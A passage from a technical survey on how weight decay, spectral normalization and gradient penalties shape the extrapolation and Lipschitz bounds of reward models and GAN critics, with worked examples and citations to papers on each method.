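A bound on L only limits how steep a network can be. In *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019) answer a more exact question for networks with one input and one hidden layer: how small can the weights be if the network has to represent a given function f? They measure the size of the weights as half the sum of their squares, excluding biases, and allow any number of hidden units.

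Each hidden unit contributes a term a·max(0, wx + b), which is flat on one side of a kink and has slope aw on the other. Doubling w and b while halving a leaves the term unchanged. Among all such rescalings, the weight decay penalty is smallest when |a| = |w|, where it equals |aw|, the size of the change in slope at the kink. The total penalty is therefore at least the function's total change of slope, which is the sum of the sizes of the slope changes at all its kinks.

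There is also a second lower limit. Far to the right, only the units that slope to the right of their kinks are on, and their slopes add up to the function's final slope there. The other units determine the slope far to the left in the same way. The cost is therefore at least the size of the sum of the two end slopes. Savarese and colleagues prove that the larger of these two limits is the exact cost:

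cost(f) = max( total change of slope, |slope far left + slope far right| ),

with both slopes measured from left to right.

Hanin (2021), in *Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D*, analyzes a network with an extra linear term, ax + b, that the penalty ignores. An overall tilt then adds nothing to the penalty, which removes the second limit and leaves only the one on the total change of slope. Hanin notes that leaving this term unpenalized is not standard practice but makes the mathematics cleaner. In the setting of Savarese and colleagues, a network has to build a tilt out of hidden units, as in x = max(0, x) − max(0, −x), and the penalty applies to their weights.

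The difference matters for inputs outside the training data. The table gives both penalties for four functions that fit the training examples from the previous section (input 0 with label 0 and input 1 with label 1). Networks A, B and C are also from that section. Beyond the data, A keeps rising, B levels off at 1, and C turns back down.

| Function | Slope far left | Slope far right | Cost (Savarese and colleagues) | Cost (Hanin) | Highest score from −10 to 10 |
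|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10, at x = 10 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1, from x = 1 onward |
| C | 1 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 1, at x = 1 only |
| Straight line y = x | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 10, at x = 10 |

The ordinary weight decay penalty is half the sum of squared weights. It is 1 for both A and B, so it does not favor leveling off over growing. C is the only function in the table whose single highest score is at a training example, and its penalty is twice as large. If the linear term is not penalized, the straight line has zero penalty, lower than all three.

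Under ordinary weight decay, other fits also have the same minimum penalty as A and B. Any fit that is straight between the two examples and then flattens gradually on either side has a penalty of 1, provided that its end slopes are between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. If the right-hand end slope is above 0, the highest score is at x = 10. Even a slope of 0 doesn't guarantee a maximum near the data, because the penalty doesn't depend on where the bend is. For example, the network 5 − max(0, 5 − x) also has a penalty of 1, but it follows y = x up to x = 5 and then stays at 5.

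### Larger datasets

For more than two examples, Savarese and colleagues prove that joining neighboring examples with straight lines gives an exact fit with the smallest possible weight penalty, as long as the two end slopes are chosen to minimize that penalty. Working out those slopes shows that the right-hand one is always between zero and the slope of the last segment, so the fit can flatten a rising trend beyond the data but never reverse it. This is because flattening the ends lowers the penalty only when the first and last segments slope the same way, and stops doing so by the time the shallower end is flat.

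Weight decay often doesn't flatten the fit beyond the training data. Suppose the labels at inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 0, 1, 0 and 1. The segments have slopes 1, −1 and 1, so the total change of slope is 4, while continuing both end segments gives end slopes that add up to only 2. Flattening either end would add a bend and increase the penalty. The fit with the smallest penalty therefore continues the last segment and predicts 8 at x = 10, well above the highest label of 1. Noise makes labels uneven, which makes this outcome more likely.

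In Hanin's setting, for every dataset, the fits with the smallest weight penalty all follow the line through the last two examples to the right of the data and the line through the first two to the left. Noise in a single label can therefore change whether the score rises or falls far from the data. Suppose most labels follow y = x, the example at x = 0.9 has label 0.9, and the last example is at x = 1. If its label is 1.05, the final slope is 1.5 and the score at x = 10 is 14.55. If its label is 0.88, the final slope is −0.2 and the score at x = 10 is −0.92.

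Hanin also proves that these fits are never steeper than the steepest line between neighboring training examples. They therefore satisfy the tightest slope bound that an exact fit allows, but they still rise without limit beyond the data if the last segment slopes upward.

The same rule helps when the data surround a peak. In both settings, the fit with the smallest penalty for the previous section's labels of 0, 1 and 0 is 1 − |x|, which has its maximum in the middle of the data.

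These theorems describe the fit with the smallest weight penalty, which training might not find. Hanin leaves open whether gradient descent converges to such a fit as the penalty's strength goes to zero. Savarese and colleagues trained networks with 20 and 100 hidden units on 10 points, using λ = 10⁻⁵, and both reached the minimum weight penalty of 4.35. The two networks represented different functions, which the theory permits when several functions share the minimum.

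The results also carry over to comparisons between answers. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the scores at the compared inputs, so once those are fixed, the penalty alone decides how the function continues elsewhere. Take a single comparison in which the input at 1 beats the input at 0, and let g be the difference between their scores. The cheapest network with this difference costs g, so training minimizes

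−log σ(g) + λg.

For λ below 0.5, the minimum is at g = ln((1 − λ)/λ), so g is 2.2 for λ = 0.1 and 4.6 for λ = 0.01. But g·A and g·B have the same loss and penalty. With λ = 0.1, g·A is 22 at x = 10, while g·B never exceeds 2.2.

With several inputs, the minimum weight norm needed to represent a function is harder to describe. Ongie and colleagues (2019), in *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*, express it using the Radon transform, which summarizes a function by its integrals over flat slices. A and B still need the same minimum norm, because a network can apply either function to a single direction of the input and ignore the rest.

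### Penalizing the biases as well

If the penalty includes the biases, A and B no longer have equal penalties. A has no biases, so its penalty is still 1. B's two biases raise its penalty to 2 with the weights as written, or to about 1.91 after rescaling the hidden unit.

This gives the growing network the smaller penalty, but only because of where the input scale has its zero. If designers subtract 2 from every input before training, the two networks need new hidden biases, 2 for A and −1 for B. A's penalty is then 3 and B's is still 2, so the network that levels off now has the smaller penalty, although the data and the functions haven't changed.

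*Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2023) gives the general rule for networks with one input and an unpenalized linear term, as in Hanin's setting. Penalizing the biases multiplies the penalty on a bend at position x by √(1 + x²), so a bend at 10 is penalized about ten times as much as an equal bend at 0. The fit with the smallest penalty is then unique and has no bends outside the range of the training inputs. Penalizing the biases therefore discourages the bends that could stop a rising score beyond the data.

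### Weight decay with bounded updates

With some optimizers, decoupled weight decay gives a strict limit on each layer's spectral norm. Muon, a recent optimizer for weight matrices, replaces each update with a matrix whose nonzero singular values are all 1, then multiplies it by the learning rate η. An update can therefore raise a layer's spectral norm by at most η, while the decay multiplies the norm by 1 − ηλ:

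new norm ≤ (1 − ηλ) × old norm + η.

The decay removes exactly as much as the update can add when a layer's norm is 1/λ. Chen, Li and Liu (2025), in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints*, prove that each step multiplies any excess over 1/λ by at most 1 − ηλ, and that a layer below the limit stays below it. With η = 0.02 and λ = 0.1, the excess halves in about 350 steps or fewer. Newhouse and colleagues point out that AdamW has no such guarantee, because nothing controls the spectral norm of its updates. They also trained 1,600 small image classifiers and found that weight decay gave better accuracy for a given Lipschitz bound with Muon than with AdamW.

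The limits multiply across layers. With λ = 0.1, each layer's norm is at most 10, so a three-layer ReLU network's slope is at most 1,000. Guaranteeing a slope of at most 1 requires λ = 1. Every layer in networks A and B has a spectral norm of 1, so both satisfy even that limit, and this stricter form of weight decay does not distinguish them either.

### Weight decay in published reward models

Recent reward models for language use very different weight decay values. *AdaJudge* (2026) trains with AdamW and a weight decay of 0.1, while *Tiny Reward Models* (2025) uses 10⁻⁵. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the over-optimization study introduced earlier, uses 10⁻³. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), a study of reward hacking, uses 1/√n for n training examples, or 0.01 for 10,000 examples.

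These values have little effect at the learning rates involved. The following table shows how much 1,000 steps would shrink the weights, assuming a decay of ηλ per step, as in PyTorch, and ignoring the updates from the loss.

| Recipe | Learning rate | Weight decay | Shrinkage over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AdaJudge* | up to 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.1 | 0.4% |
| *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ | 0.001% |
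| *Tiny Reward Models* | up to 9.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ | 0.0001% |

Some implementations don't multiply the decay by the learning rate. In that case the figure for *Tiny Reward Models* would be about 1%, still a small change.

Other recipes, including those in *RLBFF* (2025) and *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), rely on the single pass over the data that Lambert describes as common. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) tried longer training but found that one pass worked best. Its listed settings include AdamW, a batch size of 256 and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶, but no weight-decay value. *RewardBench 2* (2025) describes experiments with different learning rates and starting models.

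None of these works reports an effect of weight decay on over-optimization. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* comes closest to a suitable experiment. It trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on labels from a 70-billion-parameter model that stood in for the true reward, then used these models to select answers. It varied the number of comparisons, reward model size and label noise. The best true reward that selection could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

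Repeating that experiment with different weight-decay values would be informative only if the values were much larger. Its longest training run took 500 steps, with 300,000 comparisons in batches of 600. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, shrinking the weights by a tenth over that run would require a weight decay of about 21, which is about 20,000 times the value used in the experiment.

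## Spectral normalization

Spectral normalization divides every weight matrix by its spectral norm, so that no layer can stretch distances. This limits the network's slope directly, whereas weight decay limits it only as a side effect of keeping the weights small. The bound depends only on the weights, so it holds far from the training data as well as near it. But the score can still rise all the way to the edge of the domain, and in small ReLU networks spectral normalization makes it harder for the score to fall again after rising.

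### The algorithm

Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018), in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, developed the method for GANs, in which a generator makes images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. They replace each weight matrix W with

W / ‖W‖,

where ‖W‖ is its spectral norm. Every layer then has norm 1. The product of the layers' norms bounds the Lipschitz constant, as in the previous section, so the whole network has L ≤ 1. Multiplying the output by a fixed number gives any other bound.

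Computing the largest singular value exactly at every training step would be slow, so the algorithm estimates it by power iteration. It starts with a random vector u and repeats two steps:

v ← Wᵀu / ‖Wᵀu‖

u ← Wv / ‖Wv‖

Each round turns both vectors further towards the directions that W stretches most, and the length of Wv is the estimate of ‖W‖. In the earlier example, the matrix with 3 and 4 on the diagonal, starting from a vector with equal components gives estimates of 3.67, 3.87 and 3.95 in the first three rounds, and the true value is 4. One round per training step is enough in practice, because the weights change little between steps and each step starts from the last u.

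The estimate never exceeds the true spectral norm, because that norm is the most W can stretch any unit vector. The normalized matrix therefore tends to have a norm slightly above 1. Miyato and colleagues measured norms between 1 and 1.05 for most layers, and Newhouse and colleagues, who used two rounds per step on transformers, report an overshoot of about 10%. In a network with eight layers, a norm of 1.05 in every layer would raise the bound from 1 to 1.48.

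For convolutional layers, Miyato and colleagues flatten the filters into a matrix and normalize that matrix. This bounds the norm of the convolution only up to a factor that depends on the layer's stride and padding. A 3×3 filter that moves one pixel at a time covers each pixel up to nine times, so the normalized layer can still stretch distances by up to √9 = 3. For a 4×4 filter that moves two pixels at a time, the factor is up to 2. Their standard discriminator has four of the 3×3 layers and three of the 4×4 layers, so its Lipschitz constant is only guaranteed to be at most 3⁴ × 2³ = 648. Exact methods exist, but they usually make training more computationally demanding, according to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a review of networks with guaranteed Lipschitz bounds.

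### Setting the norm instead of penalizing it

A penalty on the spectral norm, which Yoshida and Miyato had proposed in 2017, adds a term to the training loss and lets the optimizer trade it against the fit. The final norm then depends on the data. Suppose a network with a single weight w learns labels with slope s by minimizing

(w − s)² + 0.1w².

The minimum is at w = s/1.1, so the fitted slope is 0.91 if s = 1 and 9.1 if s = 10. Spectral normalization gives a slope of 1 in both cases.

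Dividing by the spectral norm also enlarges any matrix whose norm is below 1. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, describe a variant that rescales a matrix only if its norm exceeds a chosen limit. Miyato and colleagues also tested a version that multiplies each normalized matrix by a learned number. The learned number gives the network more freedom but removes the bound, so designers must control the slope another way. A reward model with normalized hidden layers and an unconstrained final layer has the same problem.

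### A bound that holds everywhere

A penalty on gradients at sampled inputs (see the next section) has no direct effect where there are no samples. Miyato and colleagues give this as a main reason to constrain the weights instead. For a reward model with L = 1, the outward slope is at most 1 in every direction, including directions in which the training data do not vary.

The reward can still grow beyond the training data. Networks A and B, which both fit the two training examples from the earlier sections, already have layers of norm 1, so spectral normalization doesn't change them. A's reward still rises beyond the data, while B's stays level.

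### Why the bound can be loose

Two layers with the following matrices show how far the product of norms can exceed the true slope:

W₁ = diag(1, 0.1) and W₂ = diag(0.1, 1).

Here diag(a, b) is the diagonal matrix with entries a and b. Each matrix has norm 1, so the layerwise bound is 1. But W₁ shrinks the second coordinate tenfold and W₂ shrinks the first tenfold, so their product is diag(0.1, 0.1), with norm 0.1, and a ReLU between them can't increase it. With several such pairs in a row, the true slope falls tenfold per pair while the bound stays at 1. The bound is exact only if the direction that each layer stretches most feeds into the direction that the next layer stretches most.

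Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a network is NP-hard, as Kim and colleagues note, so it is impractical for large networks. The product of the layers' spectral norms gives an upper bound, which designers can make less loose by using orthogonal weight matrices, whose singular values are all 1. The product of square orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so a stack of these linear layers has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, equal to the bound. Brau and colleagues list several ways to build such matrices, including training an unconstrained square matrix θ and using exp(θ − θᵀ), which is orthogonal for every θ. ReLU units between the layers can still reduce the network's slope below the bound, because a unit has zero slope when its input is negative.

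That loss affects where a reward model can have its maximum. Network C rises to 1 at x = 1 and then falls, with a slope never steeper than 1. It needs two hidden units, with input weights of −1 and 1 and output weights of −1 and −1. Both weight matrices have spectral norm √2, so the layerwise bound is 2. Scaling the weights down until the bound is 1 would halve C's slopes, and C would no longer fit the examples.

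No other choice of weights avoids this in a ReLU network with one input and one hidden layer. Its two weight matrices are a column and a row, so the spectral norm of each is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The product of the two norms is therefore at least the weight cost from the previous section, which is 2 for C and 1 for A and B. If the layerwise bound is 1, every exact fit to the two examples has a right-hand end slope between 0 and 1. Spectral normalization with this bound thus permits the network that grows and the one that levels off, but excludes C, which has its single highest score at a training example.

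A different activation function removes this restriction. *Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin et al., 2021) studies networks that sort pairs of values instead of applying max(0, z). With suitable limits on the weights, such networks can approximate any function with Lipschitz constant 1. A sorting network can represent C with two layers of norm 1, but it can also represent A and B.

### The effect on preference training

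Because a slope bound limits the gap between two scores, it also limits how confident the reward model can be in a comparison. For answers a distance d apart, the Bradley–Terry probability is at most

σ(L·d).

If two answers are 2 apart, a reward model can assign a preference probability of at most σ(2) ≈ 0.88 with L = 1 and σ(1) ≈ 0.73 with L = 0.5. If judges prefer one of them 95% of the time, the correct score difference is ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.9, which is larger than either model can produce.

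The bound therefore resembles a temperature, a number by which designers divide the scores before converting them to probabilities. A higher temperature brings the probabilities closer to 0.5. Béthune and colleagues point out that multiplying the scores by τ inside the logistic loss has the same effect as changing the Lipschitz bound from 1 to τ. They also show that a network with a low bound can still fit complicated labels. One of their networks with L ≤ 1 reached 99.96% training accuracy on a version of CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, with randomly assigned labels.

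In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) tested how closely changing a network's Lipschitz bound resembles rescaling its outputs. They trained image classifiers with different bounds and measured calibration, which is how well predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. Calibration was best at a bound of about 32. They then took the trained network with a bound of 1 and multiplied its outputs by different factors. Calibration was best at a factor of about 1.85. If the bound only rescaled the outputs, the two numbers would be the same. Chiron and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the lower accuracy of the network with a bound of 1.

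A slope bound differs from a temperature because its effect depends on distance. With L = 1, the model can't give either of two answers 0.1 apart more than a 0.525 probability of being preferred, however strongly judges prefer one of them. It can predict almost any probability when the answers are 10 apart. Changing the temperature after training scales every reward difference by the same factor and preserves the ranking. A bound during training mostly affects close pairs with clear winners, so it can change what the model learns and how it ranks new answers. This effect does not favor answers near the training data.

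*LiST* also chooses the bound L automatically. After each pass over the data, it finds the temperature T that best calibrates the model on held-out examples and replaces L with L/T. An overconfident model has T above 1, so its bound tightens. Runs from four different starting values converged to the same bound. For a reward model, the held-out examples would be more comparisons from the same source, so the procedure could match the model's confidence to the judges' level of agreement without testing any score far from the data.

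Flatter scores also weaken the reward relative to the KL penalty in RLHF, whose strength is β. Halving every score has the same effect on the best policy as doubling β. A tighter slope bound can therefore keep a policy closer to the reference model if β stays fixed, but raising β would do the same. Lowering β to recover the usual gain in reward would cancel the effect.

### Why self-attention has no global Lipschitz constant

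Spectral normalization cannot bound the slope of a standard transformer, even if every weight matrix has norm 1. Kim and colleagues prove that dot-product self-attention, the usual kind, has no global Lipschitz constant. A self-attention layer replaces each token's vector with a weighted average over all the tokens, and the averaging weights depend on products of the inputs.

The case with one number per token shows how the slope becomes unlimited. Let the tokens be x₁, …, x_N. The first output is the average of all the x_j, with weights proportional to exp(x₁x_j). At x₁ = 0 the weights are equal. Kim and colleagues show that the rate at which this output changes with x₁ is then

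variance of x₁, …, x_N + 1/N.

For the three tokens 0, s and −s, the variance is 2s²/3. With the same weights, the slope is 1 for s = 1, about 67 for s = 10 and about 6,667 for s = 100. A small change in x₁ shifts the average towards one of the outer tokens, which moves the output farther when those tokens are farther apart.

Dot-product attention has a finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs are bounded. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that this condition is not very restrictive in practice, because the set of possible token inputs is finite. However, the known bounds grow with the sequence length and the size of the inputs, according to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026). Kim and colleagues propose a form of attention that compares tokens by distance instead of by dot product. Its Lipschitz constant is bounded over all inputs, but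 for Euclidean distance the bound still grows slightly faster than the square root of the sequence length.

Layer normalization keeps the inputs to attention bounded. But it divides by the standard deviation of a token's vector, so its slope grows without limit as that deviation approaches zero, as Brau and colleagues note. Implementations usually add a small constant ε to the variance, which limits the factor from this division to 1/√ε, or about 316 for ε = 10⁻⁵. With dozens of such layers, the product of these limits is still enormous.

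### Transformers with enforced bounds

Newhouse and colleagues changed the architecture to make a global bound possible. They removed layer normalization, divided the attention products by a larger number than usual and limited the norm of every weight matrix throughout training. They also changed the residual connections, which normally add a layer's output to its input. If the layer has slope 1, the sum can have slope 2. They used a weighted average of input and output instead, which has slope at most 1 if the layer does.

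They then trained models with 145 million parameters to predict the next token of internet text. The table shows the main results, including the largest activation (an internal value of the network) on a batch of 393,000 tokens.

| Limit on each matrix's norm | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |
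| 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |

The limits use a norm rescaled for each layer's width. The model with a useful bound was far less accurate than the baseline. The model that matched the baseline needed four times as much text, and its bound was 10²⁶⁴, an average factor of 10¹¹ for each of its 24 residual connections.

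The small activations suggest that this model was far from its worst case on ordinary text. This is weak evidence about a reward model under optimization, because the optimizer searches for unusual inputs with extreme scores. A guarantee for a reward model therefore has to cover inputs unlike those in the measured batch.

A Lipschitz bound L could certify that small changes to an answer won't reverse a reward model's preference. If one answer beats another by m points, changing either answer by a distance of less than m/L can't reverse the result. For a lead of 2 points, the safe distance is 0.2 with L = 10 and 2 × 10⁻²⁶⁴ with L = 10²⁶⁴. The second distance is useless, and the first is not much better for text, because the smallest possible edit replaces a whole token. In the units that Newhouse and colleagues use, token vectors have size at most 1, and two unrelated vectors of size 1 are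 about 1.4 apart. With L = 10, ruling out a reversal from one such replacement would require a lead of about 14 points, at which the Bradley–Terry probability already exceeds 0.999999.

They measure the distance between two texts of equal length as the largest distance at any single position, so replacing one word can count as much as replacing all of them. The maximum distance is 2, so a reward model with L = 10 could give two texts scores up to 20 points apart. Even the strictest bound in the table would allow nonsense to outscore every answer in the training data. Brau and colleagues also point out that certificates show only that a prediction is stable, and a wrong prediction can be as stable as a correct one.

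Newhouse and colleagues left tightening their bound to future work, and later results have improved only parts of the calculation. *Softmax is $1/2$-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that the output of softmax, the function that produces attention weights, changes by at most half as much as its input. Measurements on the language model GPT-2 reached a ratio of 0.4999, so the softmax bound can hardly be tightened further. Even if this result halved the contribution of each of the 12 attention layers, the overall bound would fall only from 10²⁶⁴ to about 10²⁶⁰.

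*BlockCert* (2025) certified local bounds for some of the feedforward layers in TinyLlama, a small language model. Local bounds can be much tighter than global ones, but they apply only to a limited region of inputs. *BlockCert* reports that useful global bounds of 1 for the blocks of real transformers are not currently achievable. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks, and they see Lipschitz control in transformers mainly as an aid to stable training.

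### Bounded scores from a final normalization layer

A transformer's scores can be bounded even if their slope is not. Many language models apply a normalization layer just before the final linear layer, which in a reward model is the head that produces the score. Suppose the hidden state h has width d, mean μ and variance s². Layer normalization computes

z_i = (h_i − μ) / √(s² + ε).

The squares of the z_i add up to d·s²/(s² + ε), which is never more than d. So the vector z has length at most √d, whatever the input. The layer then multiplies each z_i by a learned gain g_i and adds a learned offset b_i, and the head takes a weighted sum with weights w_i and adds a constant c:

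r = Σ w_i(g_i z_i + b_i) + c.

The offsets and c contribute a fixed amount r₀ = Σ w_i b_i + c. If G is the largest gain in absolute value, the remaining sum is at most G times the length of w times the length of z, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. This gives

|r − r₀| ≤ G·‖w‖·√d.

If the width is 4,096, the largest gain is 1 and the head has norm 1, every score lies within 64 points of r₀. The same limit holds for RMS normalization, a common variant that doesn't subtract the mean. Attention and text length don't affect this limit, because it depends only on the last two layers.

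This limits how high a wrong score can be but leaves its location open. Take a hidden state with two components, (x, 1), apply RMS normalization with gains of 1 and ε = 0, and let the head read the first component. The score is

r(x) = √2·x / √(x² + 1).

It equals 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so it fits the same two training examples as A, B and C. It increases with x everywhere, reaching 1.41 at x = 10, just below its limit of √2. Its maximum on the domain from −10 to 10 is therefore at the edge, like network A's, but exceeds the best label by 0.41 instead of 9. A head that used the second component would have the same bound, but its score, √2/√(x² + 1), would peak at x = 0.

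In a ReLU network with a final normalization layer, the hidden state usually grows linearly as the input moves far from the data. Its direction then settles and the score approaches a limit. That limit depends on the direction in which the input moves, so an optimizer can search for the direction with the highest one. This is consistent with the Q-function experiments described earlier, in which layer normalization hardly moved the highest-scoring actions.

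## Gradient penalties

A gradient penalty adds a term to the training loss that depends on how steep the network is at a sample of inputs. The steepness at an input x is the length of the gradient ∇f(x), the vector of rates at which the score changes with each component of the input. The method needs no change to the architecture, so it works on a standard transformer, whose slope spectral normalization can't bound. But it penalizes the slope only at the sampled inputs and doesn't guarantee a limit on the slope elsewhere. Its best-known form also makes gentle slopes steeper.

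### Three forms of the penalty

The best-known gradient penalty comes from Wasserstein GANs. Their discriminator, the critic, scores images, and training widens the gap between the average scores of real and generated images. Without a limit on slope, the critic could double the gap by doubling every score. If its Lipschitz constant is at most 1, the largest possible gap equals the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance the generated images would have to move to match the real ones.

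The first Wasserstein GANs limited the slope by clipping every weight to a small range. Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, found that clipped critics learned overly simple functions, and they saw similar problems with weight decay. They therefore worked on the gradient directly. A differentiable function has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 exactly when its gradient is nowhere longer than 1. Nobody can enforce this at every input, so they draw a real image x, a generated image x̃ and a random number ε between 0 and 1, and measure the gradient at a point on the line between the two images:

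x̂ = εx + (1 − ε)x̃

two-sided penalty = λ × average of (‖∇f(x̂)‖ − 1)².

"Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs" uses a penalty weight of λ = 10 in all its experiments. The penalty is two-sided, so a slope of 0.5 raises the loss as much as a slope of 1.5.

Petzka, Fischer and Lukovnikov (2017), in *On the Regularization of Wasserstein GANs*, recommend penalizing only slopes above 1:

one-sided penalty = λ × average of max(0, ‖∇f(x̂)‖ − 1)².

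Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, penalize any slope at all, measured at the real images themselves:

zero-centered penalty = (γ/2) × average of ‖∇f(x)‖².

The table shows what a single point adds to each average.

| Penalty | Where it measures the slope | Slope 0 | Slope 0.5 | Slope 1 | Slope 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided | Between real and generated samples | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
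| One-sided | Between real and generated samples | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Zero-centered | At real samples | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 4 |

Mescheder and colleagues wanted GAN training to converge. In their smallest example, all the real data sit at 0, the generator produces a single number θ, and the discriminator is a line with slope ψ. Without a penalty, training in infinitesimal steps keeps θ² + ψ² constant, so θ and ψ circle the solution at θ = ψ = 0 and never reach it. The discriminator is steepest when the generator reaches the data, so it pushes the generator past them. A zero-centered penalty pulls ψ towards 0, and training converges. Training with the two-sided penalty does not converge in this example because, as *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (2025) explains, the penalty still encourages a nonzero slope once the generator has matched the data.

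A zero-centered penalty can affect how an ordinary reward model extrapolates, even though there is no generator to destabilize. Suppose the labels are y = x for inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, and training minimizes the mean squared error plus 0.01 times the mean squared slope. If f can be any function, the best fit has a slope of about 0.99 in the middle of the data but flattens completely at both ends, reaching 0.90 at x = 1. Flattening there reduces the penalty and adds little error, because no labels lie farther out. A network that stayed flat beyond the data would keep scoring 0.90. But nearly all the flattening happens within a few tenths of the edge, so a network may not learn it. The best straight line has slope 0.89 and scores 8.98 at x = 10. The other two penalties are already zero for y = x, so they leave the score there at 10.

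### Why a penalty is not a bound

Consider the network

D(x) = ReLU(x) + 9·ReLU(x − 1).

Between 0 and 1 it equals x, so it fits the two training examples from the earlier sections and has a slope of exactly 1. If the penalty points all lie in this interval, the two-sided and one-sided penalties are zero. Above 1 the second unit switches on and the slope becomes 10, so D reaches

10 + 9 × 9 = 91

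at x = 10, whereas network A reaches 10. The zero-centered penalty is positive for D, but it is the same for A, B and D because all three are identical on the data.

Both earlier methods disfavor D. Its weight cost, as Savarese and colleagues define it, is 10, compared with 1 for A, and spectral normalization with a bound of 1 excludes it. Nothing in particular pushes training toward D, since its extra bend doesn't help fit the data, but a gradient penalty on the data does not prevent it.

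The penalty is also soft, which means that training can accept a higher penalty in exchange for a better fit. Take a single comparison between answers a distance 1 apart, with a constant slope s between them. Training with the Bradley–Terry loss and a one-sided penalty minimizes

−log σ(s) + λ·max(0, s − 1)².

The minimum is at s = 1.01 for λ = 10 and at s = 1.74 for λ = 0.1, both above the intended limit of 1.

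Terjék (2019), in *Adversarial Lipschitz Regularization*, measured a much larger overshoot in image critics. With a target of 1, the gradient lengths settled at about 5 both under a one-sided penalty with λ = 0.1 and under his own penalty, described below, with λ = 100.

Because the penalty is an average, it can also stay small when the reward model is very steep at a few points. A slope of 11 at one sampled point in 10,000 adds only (11 − 1)²/10,000 = 0.01 to the average, but an optimizer that maximizes the score can still find that point.

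Near the data, a gradient penalty has an advantage because the gradient covers every direction, including those in which the training data never vary. If the network then continues in a nearly straight line beyond the data, as Xu and colleagues observed, its outward slopes should stay close to the slopes that the penalty has limited. This makes a jump like D's less likely without ruling it out.

Terjék points out that the global limit from spectral normalization can hurt a GAN if the ideal critic is steeper outside the region containing real and generated images. The priorities are different for a reward model because the optimizer may leave that region. *Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination* (Tavasoli Naeini, Bereyhi et al., 2025) still lists gradient penalties, weight clipping and spectral normalization among the practical ways to approximate a critic with Lipschitz constant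 1.

### Two objections to the two-sided form

Gulrajani and colleagues chose a target gradient length of 1 because of a theorem about optimal critics. If generated points are paired with real points to minimize the total distance between them, and an optimal critic is differentiable, then its gradient has length 1 along the line between the two points of each pair. Petzka and colleagues object that neither condition holds in practice.

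The training algorithm pairs real and generated points at random because the pairing with the smallest total distance is unknown. Suppose the generated points are at 0 and 3 and the real points are at 1 and 2. The shortest pairing joins 0 to 1 and 3 to 2, so neither line crosses the interval from 1 to 2. A critic that rises steadily from a value of 0 at the first point to 1 at the second, stays flat until the third and falls steadily back to 0 at the fourth is therefore still optimal. Random pairing also joins 0 to 2 and 3 to 1, which puts a quarter of the penalty points in the flat stretch. With λ = 10, the two-sided penalty for this critic is 10 × ¼ = 2.5. If the critic instead climbs to 1.5 halfway between 1 and 2 and then comes back down, the penalty is zero. In a reward model, that bump would be a maximum half a point above every training example, with no data to support it. The one-sided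 penalty is zero for both critics.

Petzka and colleagues' second objection is that the two-sided penalty discourages smooth peaks. With a real point at 0 and generated points at −1 and 1, the optimal critic between them is 1 − |x|, which has a kink at the real point. They prove that a kink must appear wherever the optimal transport plan links one point to others in different directions. A ReLU network can represent the kink exactly, but a smooth approximation must have slope 0 at the top, which the penalty discourages. A reward model with a rounded peak in the middle of its data has the same problem, although designers would usually want that shape.

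The envelopes from the section on slope bounds limit these objections. For any finite set of points, both envelopes through an optimal critic's scores are also optimal, and both have a slope of 1 almost everywhere. The two-sided penalty therefore always allows at least one optimal critic, but it excludes the flat ones. It also treats the upper envelope, which rises away from the data, the same as the lower envelope, which falls.

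The one-sided form has a modest advantage in experiments on images. Petzka and colleagues trained both kinds of critic on CIFAR-10 and compared Inception scores, which are higher when a classifier is confident about each generated image and the images are varied. The one-sided form scored 7.99 against 7.84 with λ = 10, and 7.72 against 7.47 with λ = 200. With λ = 5 the scores were nearly equal, and slopes below 1 added almost nothing to the two-sided penalty, so it behaved much like the one-sided form. When the networks also received class labels, the two-sided form was slightly ahead, at 8.54 against 8.46. Earlier, Gulrajani and colleagues compared the two forms across many random architectures. The two-sided form won 100 trials to 77, but they note that this difference is not statistically significant and that the one-sided form probably works better in some settings.

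In later work, Terjék cites a method by Gemici and colleagues that addresses the first objection by approximating the optimal pairing. He also tried a two-sided version of his penalty. At λ = 10, it performed about as well as the one-sided version, but it was less stable at other values of λ.

Jolicoeur-Martineau and Mitliagkas (2019), in *Gradient Penalty from a Maximum Margin Perspective*, justify gradient penalties without using the Wasserstein distance. For a classifier whose boundary is at f = 0, the distance from an example x to the boundary is roughly

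|f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖.

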